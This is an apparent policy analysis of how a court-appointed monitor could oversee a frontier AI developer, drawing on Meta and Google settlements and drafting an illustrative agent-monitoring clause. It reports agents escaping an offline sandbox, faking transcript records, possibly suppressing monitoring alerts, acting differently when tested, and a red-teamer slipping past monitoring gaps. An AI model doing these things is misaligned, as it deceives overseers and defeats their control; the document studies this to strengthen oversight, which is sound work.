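| Share of ads within the limit | Target by April 30, 2023 | Target by August 31, 2023 | Target from December 31, 2023 | Reported, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
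| Sex, 10% limit | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% limit | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% limit | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted, checked Meta's compliance reports every four months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to provide any information needed to verify the figures, and the judge had the final say in disputes over it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the firm recalculated the 2024 results from Meta's totals for each ad and got the same percentages. The firm had no records of individual users for the period, so it tested Meta's method on 10 million invented users and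 10,000 invented ads.

Guidehouse also looked for errors that might have made Meta appear to meet its targets when it had not. For example, some ads had quite different impression totals depending on whether Meta counted by sex or by race. When Guidehouse treated all of those ads as failures, Meta still met every target.

Guidehouse carefully verified that Meta had met the targets, but it didn't examine whether more people were seeing housing ads as a result. The Princeton and USC researchers examined that from outside by buying pairs of identical ads and labeling one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system therefore reduced the variance that the settlement measured, but it also raised the cost of showing each ad, so advertisers reached fewer people with the same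 budget.

The researchers found several ways that Meta could meet the targets only on paper. If it showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would receive equal impressions and the variance could be zero. Meta could also lower the variance by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing more of it, without showing it more often to anyone else. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that this change benefits no group.

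Another loophole is that an ad with few impressions counts as much as one with many. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that the 10% target for race would let Meta exempt the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for 79% of all impressions. They didn't show that Meta had done this. They recommended separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would have mostly closed the loophole.

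Still, the court-ordered targets seem to have mattered. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which had no such targets. The researchers ran an ad for a hair product under different labels. Without the system, 60–65% of its audience was Black. The share fell to 43–44%, close to the researchers' estimate for the eligible audience, when they labeled the ad as housing, but it was still 55–60% when they labeled it as a job or credit ad. They tested only one ad, with three repetitions, but the difference is large given that Meta describes the system as the same.

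The targets stopped rising at the end of 2023. By the middle of 2024, Meta was exceeding them by three to eight percentage points and had no duty to improve further.

### Why catastrophic risk has no equivalent number

The Justice Department and Meta could agree on a number because the harm was common and easy to count. Meta ran housing ads steadily, and each one produced a result soon after it ran. The eligible audience provided a baseline, and civil rights law had already established which differences mattered. The parties could also tolerate some failures, so almost one ad in five could miss the 10% limit for race without putting Meta in violation.

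None of this is true of a catastrophe such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. It might never happen, so a year without one is weak evidence that the developer was careful. No one would accept a target of preventing 81% of such catastrophes.

Testing can't easily show that a model's failures are very rare. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and a widely used model may handle more requests than that in a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for cases the tests missed.

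Developers have many scores from evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but there is no agreed method for converting a score, such as 80% correct on a set of difficult virology questions, into the probability of an outbreak. A decree that capped the score would also give the developer a reason to choose harder questions or train the model to do badly on that test.

The parties could more easily agree on numbers for the safeguards themselves, such as the share of agent activity the company monitors, the time it takes to stop an escaped agent, or the share of planted attacks its monitoring catches. A company could meet all these targets and still pose an unacceptable risk. But a monitor could check them, and missing one would be a reason to intervene before anyone was hurt.

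### Binding a company to its own framework

A decree could avoid much of this drafting by ordering the developer to follow its own safety framework. The monitor would check the developer's conduct against that framework. A framework can also stay current, because the developer keeps revising it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates checking that a developer follows its safety framework from checking that the framework is adequate. The group would let accredited private organizations help check compliance but would always leave judging adequacy to the government. A court monitor enforcing a company's own framework would check only compliance, so a developer with weak standards could pass every inspection.

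Some frameworks are also too vague for a monitor to check. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticizes Meta's framework for using terms such as "significant uplift" to define how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results show significant uplift.

OpenAI's case raises the even simpler question of which document counts as its framework. The company has had a Preparedness Framework for years, and in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and identifies these differences.

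| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the "critical" level, the highest | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent role |
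| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI kept the older framework in effect, so it can answer that it only added a document for legal compliance. It also acted on the older framework in 2026, when it paused some training and evaluation as its Astra model approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But the critics point out that only breaches of the newer document expose OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. If a decree required OpenAI to follow "its safety framework," the company could argue that the phrase meant the weaker document. The decree would have to identify the document and version, and preferably attach a copy.

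Even the stronger text was incomplete, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't list safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. By September 2026 it had designated Astra as critical for cyberattacks but hadn't updated the framework, so a monitor would have had no written standard to apply to the most dangerous model. In August, OpenAI had said it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. That may have been sensible, but the company was choosing the standard while already working on the model.

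Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can change its own safety commitments. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. But Ayobami notes that an earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without adequate protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular reports on risk.

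Anthropic's defense was that stopping alone wouldn't make anyone safer if less careful developers kept going. That is a reasonable argument about strategy, but it would be hard to accommodate in a decree. A decree binding Anthropic to its policy "as amended from time to time" would have let the company remove the most important obligation without violating anything. Anthropic would have had good reason not to sign a decree that attached the old version, because it might have had to pause while its competitors continued.

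A middle course is to let the company strengthen its framework whenever it likes but require the state's consent or the judge's approval to weaken it. ARI proposes something similar for federal standards, under which technical requirements can change but the margin of safety can't fall. The parties would still have to agree on whether a given change weakens the framework. That may be hard to judge if, for example, a developer replaces human review with an automated system that is faster but misses different things.

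The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about the meaning of existing wording in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "high" cyber capability, one level below critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work inside the company, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

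OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that the text contained no such condition and that OpenAI couldn't rule out that ability anyway. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed."

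The two sides mostly disagreed about what the framework required, so a monitor couldn't have settled this by inspecting more records. A decree could have prevented the dispute by requiring OpenAI to submit doubtful readings in writing before release and to follow the stricter reading until the judge decided. ARI would be about as strict, halting development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. But a weak objection could then delay a model for weeks, so a company would probably insist on a short deadline for the ruling.

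### A clause on monitoring agents inside the company

Monitoring of internal agents is well suited to a precise duty. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to screen models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the Hugging Face attack. A monitor can measure such gaps in coverage. The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any decree or proposal.

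1. *Definition.* A covered agent is any AI agent that the company runs in training, evaluation or internal deployment, if its model matches or exceeds a named reference model on the tests in Appendix A, or if the company has not yet run those tests. An action counts as monitored only if a system that the agent cannot alter records it, screens it within ten minutes, and sends any alert to an employee with authority to stop the agent.
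2. *Threshold.* Each month the company shall monitor at least 99.5% of covered agents' actions in training, 99.5% in evaluation and 99.5% in internal deployment. It shall monitor every action of any agent that has internet access or administrator rights.
3. *Evidence.* The company shall keep its monitoring logs for two years, along with a separate record of every job on its computing clusters. The monitor may compare the two and may plant test actions without warning.
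4. *Exception.* If monitoring fails, the company may keep an agent running for up to four hours after removing its internet access and administrator rights. A named executive shall approve this in writing, and the actions shall count as unmonitored.
5. *Update.* The company may switch to a new monitoring method after showing the monitor that it catches at least as many planted test actions as the old one. The company and the state shall review the threshold and Appendix A every six months. They may not lower the threshold or narrow the definition without the judge's approval.

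The thresholds are separate because a single average would let OpenAI neglect evaluations, much as Meta could have left out its largest ads. The record of computing jobs matters because monitoring logs can't reveal an agent that was never monitored.

The clause could still fail. If covered agents took 100 million actions a month, OpenAI could leave 500,000 unmonitored and still comply, and the agents took only about 17,000 in the Hugging Face attack. The rule for agents with internet access is supposed to cover the dangerous ones, but in July the agents got online by breaking out of an environment meant to keep them offline. A company that didn't know about the breakout would have classified them as agents without internet access.

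OpenAI could also monitor every recorded job and still notice very little. A screening system might flag so many harmless actions that employees start dismissing its alerts, or it might miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought to plant as a test. The record of jobs would be incomplete if staff ran agents on rented computers or a laptop.

The figure of 99.5% is a guess, because outsiders don't know what share of agent activity OpenAI can monitor or what it would cost to monitor the rest. The parties could follow the timetable from the Meta housing case by signing the decree first, spending six months measuring coverage, and then agreeing on the number. If they couldn't agree, the state could resume its lawsuit.

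## Who would do the monitoring

Checking even the illustrative clause on agent monitoring would take several kinds of expertise. An auditor would compare OpenAI's monitoring logs with its record of computing jobs and look for agents missing from the logs. A machine learning engineer would know where else agents might be running and whether a job labeled as data processing was really a training run. A security specialist would try to break out of the sandbox and turn off the monitoring from inside it. Someone experienced in model evaluation would design the planted test actions, which have to resemble what a capable agent would do. If an employee had dismissed an alert, an investigator would interview that employee and look for messages from the time. A lawyer would then work out whether the facts amounted to a violation and present them in a form a judge could use.

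Courts and prosecutors have traditionally chosen former prosecutors or judges as monitors, and their experience prepares them well for interviews and legal work. A former prosecutor could have found the advice, given weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI didn't need to stop its evaluation. But judging whether that advice was reasonable requires knowing what the network records showed that day and how an expert would have read them. A monitor without that knowledge would have to ask OpenAI's engineers, whose decisions might be at issue.

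Monitors who are lawyers can hire people with the expertise they lack. Michael Bromwich, the former prosecutor who became Apple's monitor in 2013, had little antitrust experience, so he hired an antitrust lawyer. Apple complained about both men's fees after receiving a bill of about $138,000 for the first two weeks. At an AI developer, the monitor's technical staff would do most of the inspecting, so choosing them well would matter at least as much as choosing the monitor.

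Engineers who serve as monitors would also need lawyers. In the game company Epic's lawsuit over Google's app store, a technical committee accepted Google's plan to put rival app stores on a separate page from its search results. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) quotes an objection that the committee did this "on grounds that are inconsistent with the trial record." Whether or not the objection was right, a court won't uphold a technically sound decision that departs from its order.

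### The Google search committee

A federal judge created a larger committee after Google lost a trial over its search monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share some search data with competitors, and assigns five experts to check compliance and help work out how to share the data. Together, they should cover fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data security. Google didn't consent to these terms, but a state could copy the design into a consent decree.

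The Justice Department, a group of states and Google each choose one committee member. A majority of those three then chooses the other two, and the judge fills any seat they can't agree on. Either side can object to a candidate only on the grounds that the person lacks the required expertise or has a conflict of interest, and the judge settles the objection. Members serve for 30 or 36 months and can serve further terms. Under the same method, OpenAI would choose one member of its committee, but the other two initial members could outvote that person on the last two seats.

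The conflict rules bar anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or who served as a party's expert in the case. Members also can't work for Google or a competitor while they serve or for a year afterward, unless the judge approves. The same rules apply to the committee's staff and consultants.

The committee can interview employees, copy documents, study source code and get reasonable access to any system that Google's staff can use. It reports to the governments every three months for three years and every six months after that. If it suspects a violation, it has to tell them immediately.

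Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* names the committee's five members. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who chairs the committee. The states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell. Those three added Dirk Bergemann, who teaches economics and computer science at Yale, and CJ Saretto, the technology chief of a legal services company, who had spent 14 years at Microsoft. A longer ban on past employment might have excluded the three members who had worked for Microsoft or AOL.

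The committee took months to start work. The judge issued the final judgment on December 5, 2025 and appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026. They couldn't start until March 30, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), because the parties first had to negotiate agreements on the members' services, confidentiality and protection from legal claims. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* reports that Google resisted the members' pay and suggested part-time roles. According to PYMNTS, the two sides disagreed in court about whether the first terms should last three years or one.

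By early May the committee had formed a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and received its first money from Google. It still had no signed agreement giving it access to source code, and Google hadn't arranged the security standards interview that the committee had requested on April 2. The last two members joined later that month.

Disputes continued. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that the judge decided in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. In the fall Google argued that the governments' proposed measures went further than the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

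The judge had expected the setup to take a year and made the judgment last six years to allow for it. A year of setup is much too long for a frontier developer. California and OpenAI could avoid much of the delay by naming the monitor and signing the agreements on pay, confidentiality and source code before they asked a judge to enter the decree. They would have more reason to compromise then, because neither would yet have the settlement it wanted.

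### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook relies on an independent auditor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a judgment on August 26, 2026, the same day the parties asked her to, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Fifty-one attorneys general joined, while Texas made a separate deal. The auditor reports to a bipartisan State Committee of up to six attorney general offices, appointed by the settling states. A joint settlement with OpenAI would need a similar committee, or its monitor could spend much of its time answering questions from individual states.

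The auditor's tasks are narrower than those of Google's committee. For example, Meta must certify each year how many accounts it acted against because they belonged to children under 13. The auditor examines how Meta recorded those actions and calculated the total, then reports the confirmed number to the states along with Meta's target for the year. If Meta misses a target, it must explain the shortfall to the auditor.

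Specialists other than the auditor do some of the technical testing. Within a year, any commercial age-checking method Meta uses must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. An accredited third party has to test each method annually, so the auditor doesn't need to be an expert in estimating age from a face. The auditor can still demand relevant raw data, internal messages, and access to staff and systems. The public will get summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

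The auditor starts two months after the settlement takes effect and finishes 120 days after its fifth final report. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years. If the reports are annual, Meta will spend nearly half that period without the auditor, though the court could still enforce the terms.

Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, although nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico won its own court order against Meta earlier that month but couldn't get comparable oversight. This is only one comparison, but it gives states another reason to prefer a settlement.

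An auditor like Meta's could check many of the numbers in an AI decree, such as the share of agent actions that OpenAI monitors. It would be less suited to deciding whether an evaluation was good enough, which requires the kind of technical judgment that Google's committee exists to provide. Frontier AI evaluation also lacks an accreditation system as established as the one for age checks. A better arrangement for OpenAI would probably be a small committee that decides what to examine, has its own staff check records, and uses outside specialists to run difficult tests.

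### How many people could do it

Very few people have inspected a frontier developer from the inside. Charnock and colleagues describe two embedded assessments, both in 2026. In the first, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Other organizations, such as SecureBio, have tested developers' models without examining the companies' internal systems.

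Monitoring under a decree would need far more labor than METR's three weeks at Anthropic. Ten technical specialists working full time at OpenAI, for example, would put in about 450 person-weeks a year after holidays, or 150 times as much. Ten is only an illustration, but a smaller team would struggle to follow training, evaluation, internal deployment and product updates at once.

Other work requires the same people. Charnock and colleagues note that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised to do so continuously. Illinois requires annual audits, and the European Union's code of practice calls for qualified external evaluators. Google's search committee is hiring too. *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (Hale, 2026) reports that a second federal case, over Google's advertising technology,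 will also bring in a monitor. The Google jobs are mostly for data and security engineers, so they have less effect on the supply of model evaluators.

The shortage is worse in some fields than in others. Accounting firms, security companies and law firms could supply much of the team. The hardest people to find would be those who can tell whether an evaluation would have caught a dangerous ability, or recognize a safety decision in a training configuration. Many of them work for frontier developers. The monitor could also recruit from universities and government institutes. Because OpenAI would be paying, the monitor could offer higher salaries than a state agency, but it would have more trouble matching the shares that AI companies give their staff.

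A decree could reduce oversight of other developers. If METR assigned its best people to monitor OpenAI for five years, fewer would be available to examine Anthropic or Google. Copying the conflict rule from the Google judgment might make this worse, because that rule bars committee members from doing "any work" for a competitor, which a judge could read to cover an independent assessment of Anthropic. The rule would need an exception for such assessments, or one decree could prevent the most experienced evaluator from assessing any other developer.

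### Independence

Nearly every plan for a monitor has the company pay, since the public would otherwise have to. The monitor might then be lenient with the company to keep the work or win more of it. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC paid $25 million to settle with New York's banking regulator, which had found that PwC softened a report on a Japanese bank under pressure from the bank.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested an alternative in a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several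 things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the payment method, but it suggests that a company can bear the cost of an honest audit if it doesn't control the auditor.

The Google judgment keeps Google from using its payments to pressure the committee. Google has ten days to object to a bill and must prove the bill is unreasonable. It must put the disputed money in escrow, and it usually has to cover the committee's legal costs even if it wins. Late payment violates the judgment. A decree with OpenAI could go further by requiring the company to deposit each year's budget with the court in advance. OpenAI would reasonably want a cap on that budget.

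Besides money, a developer can offer an evaluator access to its models. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator needs such access for its other research, and a developer could withdraw it after a harsh report. A decree could require OpenAI to give the monitor whatever access it needs, regardless of its findings. But the decree couldn't stop other developers from deciding that an organization that had been tough on OpenAI was too risky to invite.

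Banking and auditing have rules for most of these problems. Those rules work in fields with many thousands of qualified people, but some would be costly to apply to AI.

| Safeguard | In US banking or auditing | Cost in a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period for individuals | A senior examiner can't work for a bank for a year after leaving the government, if the examiner recently oversaw that bank | Specialists may refuse the job unless someone pays them for the year |
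| Cooling-off period for firms | A firm generally can't audit a public company that hired a member of its audit team as a top financial executive within the past year | OpenAI could disqualify one of very few evaluators by hiring its staff |
| Rotation | The lead partner on a public company's audit must step aside after five years | The monitor loses the people who know the company's systems best |
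| Ban on other services | An auditor can't design a client's financial systems or keep its books | Evaluators who helped OpenAI improve its safeguards can't take part |
| Ban on financial interests | Auditors can't own shares in companies they audit | Former employees may have to give up valuable shares that are hard to sell |

Cooling-off periods are the most difficult of these because the labor market is so concentrated. In August 2026 Google and the governments proposed a list of companies that committee members and staff couldn't join for a year without special approval. The list, given in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. Google was already off limits. A machine learning engineer who left the committee would therefore be unable to join most of the leading AI companies during that year.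 An engineer who served for two years and then waited for one would be out of that job market for three years.

A ban on joining the company under review keeps a monitor from going easy on a future employer. A ban on joining competitors mainly protects trade secrets, so it could be narrower. A former monitor of OpenAI might be free to study biological risks at Anthropic but not to work on training methods the monitor had seen at OpenAI. Under the Google proposal, someone can request this kind of exception to join a company on the list, but the request must identify the unit and state that the work won't support search or generative AI products. That condition would still exclude most jobs at an AI developer, so a decree for OpenAI would need to include a broader exception or provide for former monitors to be paid during the waiting period.

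The rule on past employment should be lighter, because people who have worked at a frontier developer know where to look for problems. The Google judgment's six-month limit seems reasonable for most staff, but anyone who designed the sandbox or approved the evaluation under investigation should stay out of that part of the work permanently.

Financial interests can also be indirect. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If a group with such a donor monitored OpenAI, the company could argue that the donor would profit from OpenAI's troubles. People who know enough to design oversight often have some interest in the result. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for Google's committee, and one contributor worked for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. A judge would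 want to know about that connection, even though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

OpenAI might also object to a monitor's beliefs. Many evaluators entered the field because they think advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, while some engineers with similar skills think such fears are holding back a useful technology. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave few experts, so it makes more sense to exclude only those who have taken a public position on whether OpenAI violated the law or the decree, and to require the rest to disclose their views and funding. A committee with members chosen by each side would also help, provided its members had to show the evidence behind their findings.

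### Using AI to read the logs

No team of this size could read all the records itself. One person would need about 12 working years to read the 141,000 evaluation transcripts that Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face attack, at ten minutes per transcript. OpenAI's investigators had to give much of their analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

AI tools are safer for finding violations than for ruling them out. If a tool flags 200 suspicious transcripts, people can read all of them and discard the false alarms. But if it marks the other 140,800 as harmless, the monitor has little idea what the tool missed. If staff read a random 300 of those and found no problems, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the 140,800, or roughly 1,400 transcripts, contained violations. Anthropic eventually found four incidents in its files,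 and a sample of 300 would almost certainly have missed all of them.

Planting realistic incidents in the logs would be a better test. If the tool caught all 60 planted incidents, the monitor could be 95% confident that the tool catches at least about 95% of incidents like them. Since planted incidents can't cover every kind of attack, the monitor would also need evidence from network records, employees and outside victims.

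If the monitor used OpenAI's own models for this work, they might miss tricks that similar models use, and language models tend to favor text they wrote themselves. OpenAI could also change the model without telling the monitor, or see what the monitor was searching for. The company has acknowledged that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, so a monitor would have good reason not to let similar agents review the logs unsupervised.

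Sending the logs to Anthropic's or Google's models could expose OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Running a model with downloadable weights on the monitor's own computers would keep the logs private, but such models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. The monitor would probably do best to run a downloadable model alongside a fixed version of an OpenAI model, test both with the same planted incidents, and have people read the transcripts on which the two disagree. Even without an OpenAI model, the monitor may need some of OpenAI's software to open the logs.

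## Access to models, records and staff

OpenAI has shown invited researchers far more than it has given California under subpoena. In August 2026, a team of three invited researchers had about 1,300 transcripts from agents connected with the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' raw reasoning. California says its subpoena produced mostly public material. But the researchers worked on OpenAI's terms. A court decree that gave a monitor equally deep access would have to define that access precisely, because a company that dislikes an investigation can spend months disputing what the monitor may see.

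### From public documents to live systems

The table ranks the kinds of access a monitor might have, from least to most. Each level assumes the ones above it.

| Access | What a monitor could verify | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised, and whether its statements are consistent | Whether the tests took place as described |
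| Queries to a finished model | What the model does for users, and how well its refusals hold up | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Which dangerous tasks the model can do | How training shaped the model |
| Model internals and training checkpoints | How the model's behavior changed during training | How staff use and supervise the model |
| Live systems, logs, messages and staff | Whether safeguards run in practice, and who approved what | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

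A monitor could check compliance with a few duties using only public documents. If a decree required OpenAI to publish a system card before each release, anyone could check that it had. Public documents are much less useful for a model that OpenAI uses only internally, which may have no system card.

Most outside evaluators have worked at the next level, where they send requests to a model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) and study the replies. This works well for checking promises about the product, such as how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds: whether a model has a capability, how well a safeguard resists attack, and how models compare under the same conditions. All three concern models, so a monitor could test every such claim without learning whether OpenAI had secured its sandbox. OpenAI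 also warns that refusals can distort a result, since a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

A version without safeguards largely removes that problem, because it attempts requests that the public version would refuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a related kind of access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally. Their answers included unpublished information, but a monitor would need some way to check them.

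Training checkpoints show how a behavior developed. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also cite evidence that signs of a model secretly pursuing its own goal can grow during training and then disappear from its written reasoning. A monitor who tested only the final version could miss these signs. Checkpoints are fairly easy to share, since evaluators can test them through an API while training continues. Model internals are more sensitive because they include the weights.

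Most questions about the company's conduct require the last level of access. A monitor can't tell from a checkpoint whether anyone reviewed an alert, or which systems an agent could reach at the time. METR found flaws at Anthropic that it considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

A monitor can inspect records only if the company kept them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes what investigators need to explain an incident. Some of it is technical, such as what an agent did and how its task or permissions changed. The rest concerns the organization, including the risks it assumed, the safeguards it documented, and how staff approved decisions or passed on warnings. A decree should require OpenAI to keep both kinds of record. OpenAI may also start producing another useful record. In *Towards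 safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run in which a model learns by practicing tasks. A monitor could compare that documentation with what happened during the run.

Interviews fill gaps in the records. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated systems, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure comes from ordinary service failures, so it may not apply to escaped agents, but it suggests that a monitor who read only automated alerts would miss many incidents.

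### Three assessments from inside

METR and Redwood Research reached parts of this last level in 2026. Besides the two assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, they carried out a third and made it public in October.

| | Anthropic's agent monitoring | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March | July 29 to August 16 | July 21 to August 11 |
| Team | One person from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
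| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits | Three weeks |
| Access | Internal monitoring systems | Transcripts, agents' messages, answers from staff | Code, settings, documents, about a dozen interviews |
| Main limit | Covered only part of the monitoring | Seven agreed questions | Covered the system only as it was by July 21 |
| What followed | Anthropic fixed one flaw within a day | A public report, which OpenAI also used for its own | A 61-page internal report; OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its production safeguards |

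At Anthropic, a METR employee played the part of a misbehaving agent and got past the existing monitoring with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The monitoring didn't cover the employee's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks it would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had. METR also concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same. A judge would need to hear about both the employee's success and this conclusion, because a current model may not be able to exploit a gap that an expert can.

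The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more constrained. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and then to supply more transcripts after they said the set was incomplete. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the analysis. They found that agents had faked part of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every fake they saw was small. A monitor would therefore need to check transcripts against other records that agents can't alter.

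The team couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, and its agreement with OpenAI left out some of the questions a court would care about most. These included whether the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgment calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the report wasn't truly independent because the investigators' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That seems too harsh on the findings, which were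 unflattering to OpenAI, but it is a fair criticism of the arrangement.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts or rebuilding the environments, and interviewing staff. Investigators could then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

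For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had wider access to OpenAI's systems and a different task. They estimated how much agent activity the company monitored, examined whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring, and found several gaps. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

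That estimate suggests that the 99.5% threshold in the illustrative clause on agent monitoring would be demanding. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the clause counts individual actions and OpenAI has changed its system since July. But even the top of the range would leave 6% of traffic unmonitored, twelve times what the clause allows. The range is also very wide for an estimate by a team with access to the code, so the parties would need a better way to measure coverage before they agreed on a number.

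Neither team at OpenAI tested the company's repairs. One had agreed not to examine them, and the other studied the system as it was before the repairs were finished. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated those fixes. A monitor who stayed for years could return to check whether such repairs worked.

### The GovAI proposal

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organization GovAI, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators covering at least three subjects. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, including how quickly staff review alerts. They would test the sandboxes and permissions meant to contain an agent when monitoring fails. They would also study alignment, meaning whether models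 reliably pursue their developers' intended goals, from training through to use.

The evaluators' access would match that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. This would be a good standard for a decree to borrow because the monitor's access would change along with the staff's. If OpenAI replaced its logging system, the monitor would get access to the new one when the staff did, without the court having to amend the order.

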